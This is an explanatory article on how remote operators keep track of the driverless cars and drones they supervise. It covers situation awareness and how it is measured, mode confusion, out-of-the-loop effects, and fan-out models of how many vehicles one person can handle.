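# How Remote Operators Understand the Autonomous Vehicles and Drones They Supervise

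## What remote supervisors do and what they have to know

Remote operators work in control rooms, where they watch, advise or drive automated vehicles that have nobody at the controls on board. Companies that run driverless taxis, trucks, shuttles and drones employ them because automated driving systems (the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver) still cannot resolve some situations alone. One operator often covers several vehicles and knows them only through camera images, maps and status messages.

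When a driverless car stops behind a parked lorry in a narrow street, and can only get past by crossing a solid centre line into the oncoming lane, a remote supervisor has to work out why it has stopped. The view from the forward camera is the same for several possible reasons. The car may be waiting for a gap in the traffic, in which case it will go round the lorry by itself within half a minute. Its software may have classified the lorry as the tail of a queue, in which case the car could stand there until the lorry's driver comes back. Or a sensor may have failed, leaving the car unable to move.

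### Watching, advising and driving

In 2021, SAE, the engineering body whose J3016 standard defines the levels of driving automation, added two remote roles to that standard. In an interview about the change, SAE (2021) gave the example of a driverless car that is blocked by a double-parked vehicle and signals a person in the fleet's operations centre. The magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) described the two ways that person can help. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes the car past the obstacle over a wireless link, using the car's cameras and a joystick. In remote assistance, the person sends instructions that the car carries out on its own. SAE classifies a car that needs remote driving as Level 3, where the system relies on a human to take over, and a car that needs only remote assistance as Level 4, where the system can bring the car to a safe stop without a human.

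*Connected and automated mobility* (2023), an industry vocabulary from the British Standards Institution (BSI), defines remote monitoring as "continual oversight" of one or more vehicles from beyond line of sight. Remote assistance means giving information or advice to the vehicle, its occupants or other road users, and excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention. Remote driving means steering, braking, releasing a brake or accelerating from a distance. It also includes watching the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". Someone who watches a stopped car with a finger over an emergency brake is therefore driving, even without pressing it, while someone who watches the same picture in order to report to a colleague is monitoring.

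BSI's 2022 edition defined remote driving more narrowly, as performing the driving task in real time. BSI took the later, wider wording from the Law Commission's advice to the UK government. It withdrew the 2023 edition in March 2025, and the successor, *Connected and automated mobility (CAM) vocabulary*, follows the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Other jurisdictions use other terms. DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry, cites an EU regulation with a "remote intervention operator", who may do some of an on-board operator's tasks from outside the vehicle but may not drive it. These texts all concern road vehicles, but the same activities exist for drones. A person may watch several drones on a map, approve a new route for one, or fly it by hand.

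What an operator knows depends a great deal on whether the operator or the vehicle has to notice the problem. In remote monitoring the operator has to notice it, while in remote assistance the vehicle's own system detects a difficulty and sends a request, which is why BSI, following SAE, once had the words "event-driven" in its definition. AVSC (2023), an industry safety consortium, calls the conditions in which a vehicle can make such a request "triggers". Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a remote assistance service in which agents answer specific requests from the company's driverless taxis without continuously monitoring any vehicle, and the driving system can reject their advice. In Bogg and Birrell's simulator study, *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), participants instead monitored up to nine cars, picked out those that were stuck, and passed each one to an imaginary colleague.

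An operator who monitors can overlook a stuck car, particularly when several others are moving on the same screen. An operator who only answers requests won't learn about a car whose software mistakes the lorry for a queue, because the software detects no problem and sends no request. This operator also starts each case knowing less about the street and the traffic than someone who has watched the car for ten minutes. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) describes how an operator answering a request will "drop in" with no earlier exposure to the scene.

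### Five questions about one stopped car

Whatever the role, the operator needs to know much the same things about the car behind the lorry: what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. The car is stationary, but it may be ready to pull out or may have shut down its driving system. The right response depends on whether it is waiting for a gap in oncoming traffic, has misread the lorry or has a failed sensor. If the car is about to pull out, an instruction from the control room comes at a bad moment.

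The operator then has to decide whether the car needs help. Stepping in too early wastes the operator's time and may interrupt a car that could have continued on its own, while stepping in too late leaves a bus stuck behind it. People find this hard to judge from video. The 24 participants in Bogg and Birrell's simulation sometimes called for help during stops that needed none, and 53.7% of those needless calls came while a car was picking up or dropping off passengers. These passenger stops averaged 45 seconds, and participants could not see whether the passengers had finished getting in or out. One participant explained that a deliberate stop began to look like a malfunction as time passed without further information. The stops that prompted needless calls lasted 30.4 seconds on average, compared with 18.9 seconds for all stops that needed no help.

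Finally, the operator has to know what the car's system has failed to perceive. Status messages help least here, because a system that has not detected a cyclist cannot list one, so the operator has to compare the camera picture with whatever the system reports. Mutzenich and colleagues describe a British trial in which an automated car stopped for a cloud of exhaust smoke because its sensors registered it as a solid object. They also imagine a crowd in the road, where a human driver might edge forward if the pedestrians were merely in the way but would know not to if they were standing round an injured person. The software may not recognise the difference. Such failures were common in early testing. Waymo reported 110 disengagements (handovers from the automated system to a human) in California for 2019, and Mutzenich and colleagues attribute 61 of them to perception problems, a category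 that includes undetected objects, wrong predictions about other road users and bad weather. Those figures come from test cars of seven years ago and are no guide to the present rate.

### Situation awareness, mental models and workload

Researchers call the knowledge that answers these questions situation awareness. Most of the field uses the definition by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving what is in the environment, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen in the near future. In the lorry case, perception means noticing that the car has stopped, that the lorry's hazard lights are on and that its cab is empty. Comprehension means concluding from these facts that the lorry is unloading, so the car is waiting for something that will not happen soon. Projection means expecting that the car will still be there in two minutes, with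 a line of traffic behind it. An operator can succeed at one level and fail at the next, as many people would if they saw the hazard lights but didn't realise that the lorry was unloading.

People may not go through the levels in order. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) showed ten licensed drivers eight videos filmed from a moving car and asked them after each one what was happening and what would happen next. Their spoken answers mixed comprehension and prediction freely. A study of ten people watching recorded video on home computers cannot settle how trained operators think, but the result is a reason to treat the levels as kinds of knowledge and to be careful with any claim that one must be complete before the next begins.

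A mental model is a person's lasting set of beliefs about how a system works and tends to behave, which an operator carries from one vehicle to the next. Suppose an operator has learned over several months that these cars usually find their own way round a parked vehicle within 20 seconds. When a car stops behind one, the operator waits calmly. If a software update last week made the cars more cautious about crossing solid centre lines, that belief is now wrong, and the operator will wait for a manoeuvre that never comes. The operator has perceived the situation correctly, but the projection of what the car will do next is wrong because it came from an outdated mental model.

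Workload is how much of the operator's mental capacity the task takes. The lorry is a simple problem for an operator with one car to think about, but a harder one if two other cars have stopped in the same minute and a passenger in a fourth is on the phone. Workload and situation awareness affect each other but are separate. For example, an operator who has stopped paying attention has a light workload and poor awareness.

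### How researchers measure these things, and what the measures leave out

The standard test of situation awareness is the freeze-probe test, and the best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025), 31 participants worked on simulated cockpit tasks for 24 minutes. At twelve unpredictable moments, the researchers paused the task, blanked the displays and asked 18 yes-or-no questions, six each on perception, comprehension and projection. A perception question might be whether a certain fuel pump is on. A comprehension question might be whether the level in a tank is rising or falling, which a person can work out only from the state of several pumps. A projection question might be whether the tank will be below its limit within 30 seconds. In the lorry case, the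 equivalent questions would be whether the lorry's hazard lights are on, whether the lorry is part of a queue, and whether the car will move off in the next half minute.

SAGAT's great strength is that its answers are either right or wrong, but it has several limitations. With yes-or-no questions, a person who guesses throughout will get about nine of the 18 right, so a middling score means little. Researchers mostly use the test in simulators because they can't pause traffic on a public road. They also choose the questions in advance, so, as Mutzenich and colleagues point out in their video study, a driver who is well aware of the weather gets no credit for it if no question mentions it. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) collects further objections, including these two: SAGAT records snapshots and shows little of how awareness changes,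 and the pauses disturb the work. The paper also cites a review by Endsley, who designed the technique, which found that the pauses did not harm performance. In a related method, researchers ask the questions while the task continues, which avoids the pauses but gives the operator something extra to do.

Self-ratings are cheaper. In the common short form of the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants rate how much the situation demanded of their attention, how much attention they had to supply, and how well they understood what was going on. The score is

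understanding − (demand − supply).

An operator who rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 4 scores 3 (5 − 6 + 4). If demand drops to 2 in a quieter period and the other ratings stay the same, the score rises to 7, even though the operator's understanding has not improved. The more serious problem is that people do not know what they have missed. Linkov and Vanžura report that Endsley found no correlation between self-ratings and objective tests such as SAGAT, and concluded that self-ratings measure people's confidence in their own awareness. An operator who is sure that the car is just waiting will give a high rating even if that belief is wrong.

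Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Participants normally fill it in after a session, so fourteen idle minutes and one frantic minute can average out to a workload that looks comfortable. This is a drawback for remote supervision because the frantic minute may be when a car needs help.

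Sensors might offer an alternative to the questionnaires. Smith and colleagues recorded brain activity, eye movements, heart rate and other signals, and tried to predict the freeze-probe scores from them. On a measure where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, their models reached 0.36 for the total score and 0.00 for comprehension. These signals have therefore not yet made it possible to predict how well an operator understands a situation, such as why the car stopped.

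Other researchers record what operators do instead of measuring their awareness. Response time is easy to measure, but a fast response can be wrong, and a single figure combines the time the operator took to notice the car with the time spent working out the problem. Counts of missed and unnecessary interventions are closer to what matters in running a fleet. They require someone to decide beforehand which stops need help, as Bogg and Birrell did when they scripted cars that stayed put after a light had turned green or stopped without giving a reason. Researchers also have to report the two counts together. If ten of 100 stops need help, an operator who intervenes in 60, including all ten, misses none but makes 50 unnecessary interventions. Another who intervenes in eight, all of them rightly, misses two. The first operator looks better on missed interventions alone, but may only be more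 willing to intervene.

These counts suit monitoring. When operators only answer requests, a car's failure to make a necessary request is a failure of its driving system and won't appear in any operator's record. For that work, sensible measures are how long requests take to resolve and how often the advice was wrong.

### What "one operator to N vehicles" can mean

The operator-to-vehicle ratio depends on which operators and vehicles are counted, though people who discuss remote supervision often want a single number. For example, an invented company owns 600 cars. At three in the afternoon, 400 are on the road and the rest are charging or parked. Twenty people are on duty in the control room, with 16 at consoles and four on a break or managing the shift. The cars on the road are divided equally among the people at consoles, so each has 25, and each console shows six live pictures at a time.

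| What the ratio counts | Calculation | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, per person on duty | 600 ÷ 20 | 30 |
| Cars on the road, per person on duty | 400 ÷ 20 | 20 |
| One operator's assigned cars | 400 ÷ 16 | 25 |
| Cars one operator watches at once | Six pictures on the console | 6 |

Every figure in the table is correct, and a company could cite any of them, but companies tend to disclose fleet-wide figures, such as Waymo's roughly 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles. Fan-out, the estimated number of vehicles one person can operate effectively at once, is closer to the figures in the bottom rows.

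A fleet ratio also doesn't show how often the cars need help. Suppose the company stops showing its operators live pictures, so that they only answer requests. If each car on the road sends one request every two hours, and each request takes three minutes, the 16 operators receive 200 requests an hour and each is busy for 37.5 minutes. If the cars improve and send one request every 20 hours, each operator is busy for less than four minutes an hour. The fleet ratio is 30 in both cases. It would also be 30 if the operators had to watch all their cars continuously. A participant with nine cars on the screen in Bogg and Birrell's simulation was watching more vehicles at once than anyone in this company, although the company's published ratio would be more than three times as high.

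## How an operator comes to understand a vehicle, and loses that understanding

An operator with nine cars on the screen can examine only one closely at a time. The operator knows about the other eight largely from memory, which becomes outdated as those cars drive on, stop or get stuck.

### From a first glance to a prediction

Suppose an operator monitors three cars on a screen that shows one car's video at a time, next to a map with a dot for each car. The operator might first turn to a car because of an alarm, a dot that has stopped moving, or a habit of checking the cars in order. The operator opens the video and sees that the car is stationary behind a lorry, traffic is coming the other way, and the status line reads "waiting".

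None of these cues shows why the car stopped. The operator infers the reason from a mental model, in this case the belief that these cars wait for a gap and then drive round parked vehicles. From the same belief, the operator predicts that the car will move off within half a minute, and so feels free to look at another car.

From then on the operator works from memory, and can leave the car alone for a while without harm if the prediction was good. If the prediction was bad, or if something in the street changes, that memory becomes outdated and the operator cannot tell when.

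In practice the steps overlap. In their study of people describing road videos, Mutzenich and colleagues mention an older view of perception as a cycle, in which people's expectations guide what they look for and what they find changes their expectations. An operator who thinks the car is waiting for a gap will look at the oncoming lane first and may overlook the lorry's hazard lights. An accurate mental model therefore saves a lot of time, but a faulty one can lead the operator to miss evidence that it is wrong.

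Keeping an understanding of the vehicle up to date also takes effort. In *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, Adams and Pew describe awareness as something pilots have to construct, using mental resources they also need for flying. Their cockpits can have as many as 400 gauges and other instruments. Similarly, an operator who spends 20 seconds composing an instruction for one car knows less about the others afterward. The 2026 paper *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* cites research by Wang and colleagues on how switching between tasks increases errors and delays.

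### Three cars in two minutes

In this invented example, the operator is using the screen described above. Car A is behind the lorry, car B is collecting a passenger and car C is driving along a main road.

| Time | Car on screen | What the operator believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A | A is waiting for a gap and will soon pass the lorry. B is approaching its passenger. C is driving. | All correct. |
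| 0:25 | B | B has stopped for its passenger. A is about to pass the lorry. C is driving. | All correct, but at 0:30 A's software classifies the lorry as the end of a queue. |
| 0:50 | C | C has stopped for a pedestrian. A has passed the lorry. B is about to leave. | C has a failed sensor and cannot move. A is still behind the lorry. B is about to leave. |
| 1:20 | A | A has met a second obstruction further up the street. C has driven on. B is on its way. | A is behind the same lorry. C has not moved. B is on its way. |
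| 1:40 | C | C has a fault. A is stuck behind the lorry. B is on its way. | A and C are as the operator believes. B pulled over at 1:30 because its passenger asked to get out. |

The operator's belief about A was correct at 0:25 but out of date five seconds later, while the status line still showed "waiting". When the operator returned at 1:20, they still expected A to be further up the street, so they mistook the lorry for a different vehicle and needed most of the next 20 seconds to recognise it. By 1:40, A had been standing for 70 seconds since the misclassification. In mathematical models of fleet size, this lost time counts as wait time.

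C had stopped because of a fault, but the operator thought it had stopped for a pedestrian who was in front of it. The operator watched C for half a minute without realizing the mistake, and learned of the fault only on the second visit, when the pedestrian had gone and a fault message had appeared. More frequent checks would have exposed the changes in A and B sooner. They would have helped less with C, where the operator needed a better explanation of the stop, and perhaps a display that reported the fault earlier.

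At two minutes the operator still believes that B is on its way, having last seen it 70 seconds before.

### What a control room leaves out

Remote operators get much less information about a vehicle than a driver inside it does, according to a review of their situation awareness by Mutzenich and colleagues. They cannot feel braking, the pull of the wheel or vibration from the road, so they find it harder to judge speed and stay engaged. The review draws a comparison with ships, whose crews often switch off the autopilot in rough seas and steer by hand to feel how the ship moves. Nobody can do this from the shore. Some remote drivers have described the work as driving "deaf" or as being like a game, and Mutzenich and colleagues worry that people who are in no danger themselves may underestimate the risk to those at the scene.

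Feeling the vehicle move matters most for remote driving. It is less useful to an operator who only gives advice, although a jolt might be the first sign that a car has clipped a kerb.

The limits on sight and sound affect every remote role. A person in a moving car sees nearby objects shift faster than distant ones, which helps them judge depth. A forward camera conveys less of this effect, and poor image quality weakens it further, so an operator may struggle to tell whether there is room to pass the lorry. Sound from the street, if the system transmits any, competes with the noise of the control room. But the car also has cameras and other sensors on all sides, which can show an operator things that a driver would overlook or could not see.

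Adding another picture does not always help. In *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) found that people were less aware of a road scene when a rear-view picture accompanied the forward one. In a separate experiment with 360-degree video, people made faster and more accurate choices with a headset than with an ordinary screen. The amount of video is evidently a poor guide to how well someone will understand a scene, and how it is presented deserves at least as much attention. Mutzenich and colleagues also note that headsets can cause motion sickness.

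An operator can also misjudge which way the camera is pointing, even when nothing is wrong with the video. At a robot rescue competition in 2002, one operator turned his robot's camera to examine something and forgot to turn it back. He thought he was looking straight ahead when the camera was pointing 90 degrees to the left, and he drove the robot into the crowd.

The review puts the maximum delay for useful interaction at 50 milliseconds, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 centimetres. It gives 50 milliseconds as the typical delay on 4G networks and less than 10 as the potential of 5G, but these figures come partly from telecoms companies and assume good coverage. At the time of the review, 4G did not reach 9% of the UK, and four high-definition cameras needed at least 50 megabits per second. These limits are critical for remote driving. A fraction of a second rarely matters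 when an operator is assisting a stationary car, unless the operator is approving a gap in moving traffic. The gap may close before the approval reaches the car, so safety depends on the car's own system checking it again.

Operators who connect to answer a request also miss what happened beforehand. An operator sees car A behind the lorry but does not know whether it has been there for five seconds or five minutes. The operator also does not know that the lorry's driver has just walked off with a parcel, which a person in the car would have seen.

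### The time it takes to catch up

How long an operator needs to make up for this depends on what they have to understand. People grasp the gist of an image in a fraction of a second. But in studies that Mutzenich and colleagues cite, participants needed between 7 and 20 seconds of video to reproduce the layout of traffic on a three-lane road, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' speeds relative to their own. Drivers took about eight seconds to become aware of hidden hazards. In simulators, people took about 12 seconds to feel safe enough to take control.

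Drivers inside an automated car take over much faster than remote operators. They responded to a takeover request in about three seconds on real roads, and needed five to eight seconds if they had been playing on a tablet. Mutzenich and colleagues argue that even a distracted driver retains some awareness of the road, which a remote operator does not have. The three-second figure is therefore a poor basis for planning a control room.

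The closest evidence comes from a field trial with self-driving off-road vehicles. *Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (Scholtz, Antonishek and Young, 2004) compared operators' interventions in arid and wooded terrain and analysed how long the operators took to gain situation awareness. According to the review, they took about 29 seconds when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, for instance because the ground was too rough, and 162 seconds on average when it asked for help but could not give a cause.

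The missing explanation probably accounts for only part of the 133-second difference, since problems that a vehicle cannot diagnose may also be harder for a person. The vehicles were early off-road machines with far worse sensors than today's road vehicles. Still, the times were long enough to limit how many vehicles one person could cover. Scholtz used measurements of this kind in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators* to judge that one operator could control two such robots.

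Even in the shorter time, 29 seconds, a car at 50 km/h covers about 400 metres, so an operator who starts with no knowledge of the situation cannot prevent an imminent collision. The vehicle has to stop safely on its own first, and the operator can then work out what to do. But a car stopped in a live traffic lane is still a hazard while the operator assesses the situation.

The review cites findings that operators suspend all other tasks for up to 30% of their time, or 18 minutes in every hour, to gain or regain awareness. They have to catch up on the scene again after each interruption, so designers have tried displays that help people return to an interrupted task.

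### Mode confusion and automation surprise

Even with plenty of time, an operator may misunderstand what the automation is doing. A driverless car might have different modes, or settings that determine how it behaves, for normal driving, waiting for advice, following a route an operator has drawn, and staying parked after a fault. A stationary car looks much the same on video in all of these modes.

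In *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?*, Sarter and Woods investigated mode problems in highly automated airliners. With older devices, people made mode errors by acting, for instance by pressing a key that did something they did not intend in the current mode. An airliner's automation can fly for long periods without input, and it can change mode by itself when the aircraft reaches a set altitude or to keep the aircraft within safe limits. Pilots can therefore also make errors by doing nothing, because they do not know that something needs correcting. Researchers call it an automation surprise when the automation then does something the pilots did not expect.

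One of their cases is the crash of an airliner at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude and, because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had selected before, the entry also put the automation into a descent mode that idled the engines. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not expect a mode change and so did not watch for one. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover. A crash at Strasbourg in 1992 may have had a similar origin. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, list as a possible error that the crew entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute instead of a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. In one airliner of the period, pilots entered both quantities through the same display, where the two looked almost alike.

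To find out how common such misunderstandings were, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission with several unusual events. One was an aborted takeoff, in which 13 pilots did not disconnect the automatic throttle because they did not realise it was controlling the engines. Only four handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said afterwards that he had followed standard procedure without understanding what the system was doing. A few others could describe the modes correctly in the debriefing but had failed to use that knowledge during the event.

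The pilots also had trouble noticing when something disappeared. During the final descent, the researchers removed the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and its indication vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the instrument. Similarly, a remote operator can easily look at the screen without noticing that a status message is missing or that a dot on the map isn't moving.

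*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, attributes mode problems to three difficulties: identifying the current mode, understanding how the system behaves in it, and predicting what comes next. An operator might think car A is waiting for traffic when it is waiting for advice. Another might know that A is waiting for advice but not that it will reject any route across a solid centre line. A third might approve a legal route and then turn to another car, unaware that A will stop again beyond the lorry and ask for confirmation. Each operator would benefit from different information on the screen.

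Sarter and Woods found that when several people can change a machine's settings without one another's consent, each finds it harder to keep track of the machine's state. In a control room, for example, a car may be standing still because a colleague told it to, and the video will not show that.

### Out of the loop, complacent or bored

A person who stops performing a task and only supervises it tends to be slow to take over when the automation fails. Researchers call this being out of the loop, and Mutzenich and colleagues expect it of every remote operator who responds to requests. In the classic experiment, from 1995, Endsley and Kiris gave people an expert system to help with a navigation task and then let the system fail. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions afterwards. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive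 processing, in which people who follow a recommendation think less about the information behind it. How much control people kept over the task made a considerable difference.

The slides by SA Technologies divide the problem into detecting that the system has failed and then understanding the state it is in. Both are difficult for an operator who monitors car C. Remote assistance has an advantage here, because if the car detects its own sensor fault and sends a request, the operator only has to understand the car's state.

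One remedy is to keep operators involved by leaving them part of the task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 experiment, explored divisions of work between full manual control and full automation that researchers had proposed for this purpose. This approach is hard to apply to a driverless fleet, because an operator who covers 20 cars cannot share the driving of each, and could not supervise the other 19 well while helping to drive one.

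Complacency is a readiness to leave automation unchecked because it has usually worked. Smith and colleagues note that it gets worse when people have several demanding tasks at once, which is common in fleet supervision. But complacency is hard to distinguish from sensible trust. An operator who has seen 200 cars steer themselves round a parked lorry has good reason to look elsewhere when the next one stops. If that car gets stuck, an investigator may call the operator complacent, even though the decision was reasonable on the evidence available.

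An operator's vigilance declines over hours of watching in which almost nothing happens. The operator still looks at the screen but is less likely to notice when something does happen. In long, quiet simulated missions with unmanned vehicles, operators' attention to the task declined as the hours passed, although some still performed well. Mutzenich and colleagues expect the same risk where operators receive only a few requests per shift. Better driving software would increase the risk, since operators would have even less to do between requests.

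An operator supervising several vehicles can also remember a fact correctly but attach it to the wrong vehicle. In the example above, C has the fault and A has the lorry. An operator who mixed them up might send a technician to A and a new route to C, and neither would help. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response To Understand Situational Awareness*, an experiment with pilots controlling several drones, tested a related ability by asking where a particular drone was and timing how quickly the pilot's gaze reached it. Such a test can reveal uncertainty about position, but it would not reveal this kind of mix-up, because the operator could find both cars on the map and still be wrong about which one had the fault.

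### Does situation awareness explain anything?

Some researchers think that "lost situation awareness", a label that would fit most of these failures, explains nothing. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticise concepts of this type as folk models, everyday notions that sound scientific but that no observation could prove wrong. Explanations based on them can become circular. The operator is said to have overlooked car A because of lost situation awareness, but the evidence for that loss is that the operator overlooked car A. Replacing "lost situation awareness" with "complacency" would leave the argument just as circular.

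Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that many experiments support the concepts of situation awareness, workload and trust. Researchers can measure them through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own ratings, and can back up the measurements with computer models. The reply's most important point is that awareness is distinct from performance. A person can understand a situation and still respond badly, or respond well by luck. The pilot who handled the aborted takeoff correctly without understanding the automation is an example.

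This reply answers the charge of circularity only where someone has measured awareness separately from the outcome. If a freeze-probe test at 0:50 shows that an operator wrongly believes A has passed the lorry, and the operator is then late to help A, the test result is evidence independent of the lateness. Researchers can check whether operators who give more wrong answers respond late more often, and they could find no such link, which would count against the claim. The charge still applies to an incident report that infers the operator's state of mind from the incident itself, because the report has no independent evidence of what the operator believed.

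The number of measures is a weaker argument than it appears, because it is doubtful that they all capture one thing. Self-ratings and freeze-probe scores can disagree, and bodily signals have predicted freeze-probe scores only modestly. Mutzenich developed a set of questions for remote driving and found four components in people's answers: spatial and environmental awareness, anticipated hazards, driving actions and other road users. These are subjects a person might know about, and they do not correspond neatly to perception, comprehension and projection.

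Some researchers have suggested treating situation awareness as only what a given test measures. Dekker rejects this in a later article, *The danger of losing situation awareness*, because people outside the laboratory treat situation awareness as a real thing that has effects, and investigators and courts now accuse practitioners of losing it. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to that article, contends that Dekker assumes one particular theory, in which awareness is a component inside a person that can break. The reply argues that systems, rather than individuals, lose awareness.

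The example with three cars partly supports the systems view. At 0:30, A's software changed its classification of the lorry, but the status line still read "waiting". The information existed in the car and never reached the control room, so blaming the operator's awareness would focus on the wrong part of the system. But the operator's beliefs still matter. With C, the pedestrian seemed a sufficient explanation, and a different operator with the same screen might have doubted it.

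In remote supervision, situation awareness is still a useful name for knowledge that researchers test directly, and its three levels help them decide what to ask. Investigators explaining an incident should state which of the operator's beliefs was wrong, when it became wrong and what on the screen could have corrected it, rather than attribute the incident to a loss of situation awareness. They should be equally cautious about blaming complacency, because they would have to show how often a careful operator should have checked.

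The failures do not all carry over from the cockpit equally well. Mode confusion probably does, because it arises wherever automation can change its behaviour without making the change obvious. The out-of-the-loop effect is likely to carry over too, but response times measured inside a vehicle do not. UKRI's *Situation awareness during the live operation of remote vehicles* notes that much of the research on remote vehicles uses simulation. The project aims to test people who control real vehicles and find out how their awareness changes with experience. A practised operator should recognise car A's problem sooner, but may also assume the car will manage alone, having seen many more cars drive round a lorry without help.

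## Mathematical models of how many vehicles one person can supervise

Whenever an operator checks one vehicle, they have less time for the others. Mathematical models use this limit to estimate how many vehicles one person can supervise. Fan-out models describe one operator with a fixed set of vehicles, which is closest to remote monitoring. Queueing models, also used in call centres, describe a pool of operators who answer requests from a whole fleet, as in remote assistance.

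### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, began with how a robot performs when nobody attends to it. It usually makes good progress just after receiving an instruction, but eventually it meets an obstacle, drifts off course or completes the instruction. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot can be left alone before its performance falls below a level chosen as acceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to bring it back to that level.

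Each vehicle therefore goes through a cycle of length NT + IT and occupies the operator for IT of it. The share of the operator's time that one vehicle takes up is

IT / (NT + IT).

Fan-out (FO) is the number of such shares that fit into the operator's whole time, so it is 1 divided by the share:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1.

If a driverless car runs for 600 seconds before it needs 60 seconds of help, it occupies the operator for 60 of every 660 seconds, or one eleventh of the time, so fan-out is 11. At any moment, ten cars are driving while the operator helps the eleventh. In remote driving, the neglect time is close to zero, so fan-out is close to one.

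Either doubling the neglect time to 1,200 seconds or halving the interaction time to 30 seconds would raise fan-out to 21. In practice, changing one often affects the other. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that accepts instructions written in formal logic. It could work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions might take so long that the operator would be worse off. They also point out that a robot can gain neglect time by moving more slowly, because it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A company could therefore raise its calculated fan-out by slowing its vehicles, but its passengers would arrive later.

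Neglect time is also hard to measure. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood first placed a simulated robot at a random spot, gave it a random goal and timed how long it kept going by itself. These times were consistently too long, because users redirected the robots early when they saw them heading for dead ends. Users also gave the robots short, easy goals because they did not trust them with longer ones. Olsen and Wood got better results by timing each robot from one command until it either stopped making progress or received another command.

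Fan-out calculated from a neglect time measured in tests of the vehicle alone is therefore likely to be too high for operators who monitor and can step in whenever they like. The error should be smaller for operators who only answer requests, since they cannot step in early.

Interaction time is also hard to measure, because most of it is thinking, which the computer doesn't record. Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring fan-out and using it to estimate interaction effort. To measure fan-out, researchers can add robots until the team's performance stops improving, or give someone far more robots than they can handle and count how many are working effectively at regular intervals. Dividing the neglect time by one less than the measured fan-out gives the estimate, which is good enough to compare two displays but not to determine how many seconds an operator spends on each vehicle.

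### Adding the time that vehicles wait

A fan-out of 11 requires perfect timing. Each car would have to need help at the moment the operator finished with the previous one, and the operator would have to notice at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added wait time (WT) to the formula to allow for delays:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

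The researchers divide wait time into two parts. A vehicle waits in a queue when the operator is busy with another one. It also waits when the operator does not realise that it needs attention, which the researchers attribute to a loss of situation awareness. In the three-car example, car A stood behind the lorry for over a minute because the operator did not realise that it needed help.

With 60 seconds of waiting, fan-out in the numerical example falls from 11 to 600 / (60 + 60) + 1 = 6. To get back to 11, the engineers would have to double the neglect time to 20 minutes.

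A waiting car does not take up the operator's time. With 11 cars and a minute of waiting per cycle, each car's cycle lasts 720 seconds. Helping all 11 for a minute each takes 660 seconds, so the operator could keep up. Cummings and Mitchell put wait time in the denominator because they count it as extra interaction time, during which the vehicle performs below the acceptable level. Their formula therefore gives a lower fan-out when vehicles wait longer, but a fan-out of 6 does not mean that an operator with a seventh car would run out of time. They present it as a more conservative upper limit and say it is not meant to predict exactly how many vehicles a person can control.

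### Four simulated drones

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by having 12 people supervise four simulated military drones. The participants were students, officer trainees and serving military personnel. Nine had experience as pilots, but none had operated drones in service. They had to keep the drones on schedule, reroute them when plans changed and answer questions from a simulated commander. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

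The participants were divided equally among four levels of automation:

| Level | What the computer did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule in a table of text |
| Passive | Drew the schedule as a coloured timeline |
| Active | Also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes |
| Superactive | Drew the timeline, and armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds |

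Most of the waiting came from problems the operator had not noticed. This waiting averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in queues and 82 seconds while the operator worked out and sent a solution. It made up 63% of the total in sessions with few new plans and 72% in sessions with many.

For the busier sessions, Cummings and Mitchell calculated fan-out with and without these waits. Including them lowered the estimates by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation. The drop was 36% even at the superactive level, where the operator only had to act on exceptions for weapons. A 36% drop would reduce the 11 cars in the earlier example to about seven, and a 67% drop would reduce them to fewer than four.

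More computer help did not always shorten the waits. People at the active level became preoccupied with the busy periods the computer predicted and spent their spare time adjusting the schedule. A recommended change sometimes removed one conflict and created another. Drones that needed attention went unnoticed, and long queues formed late in the session. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these participants were not effectively controlling even the four drones they had.

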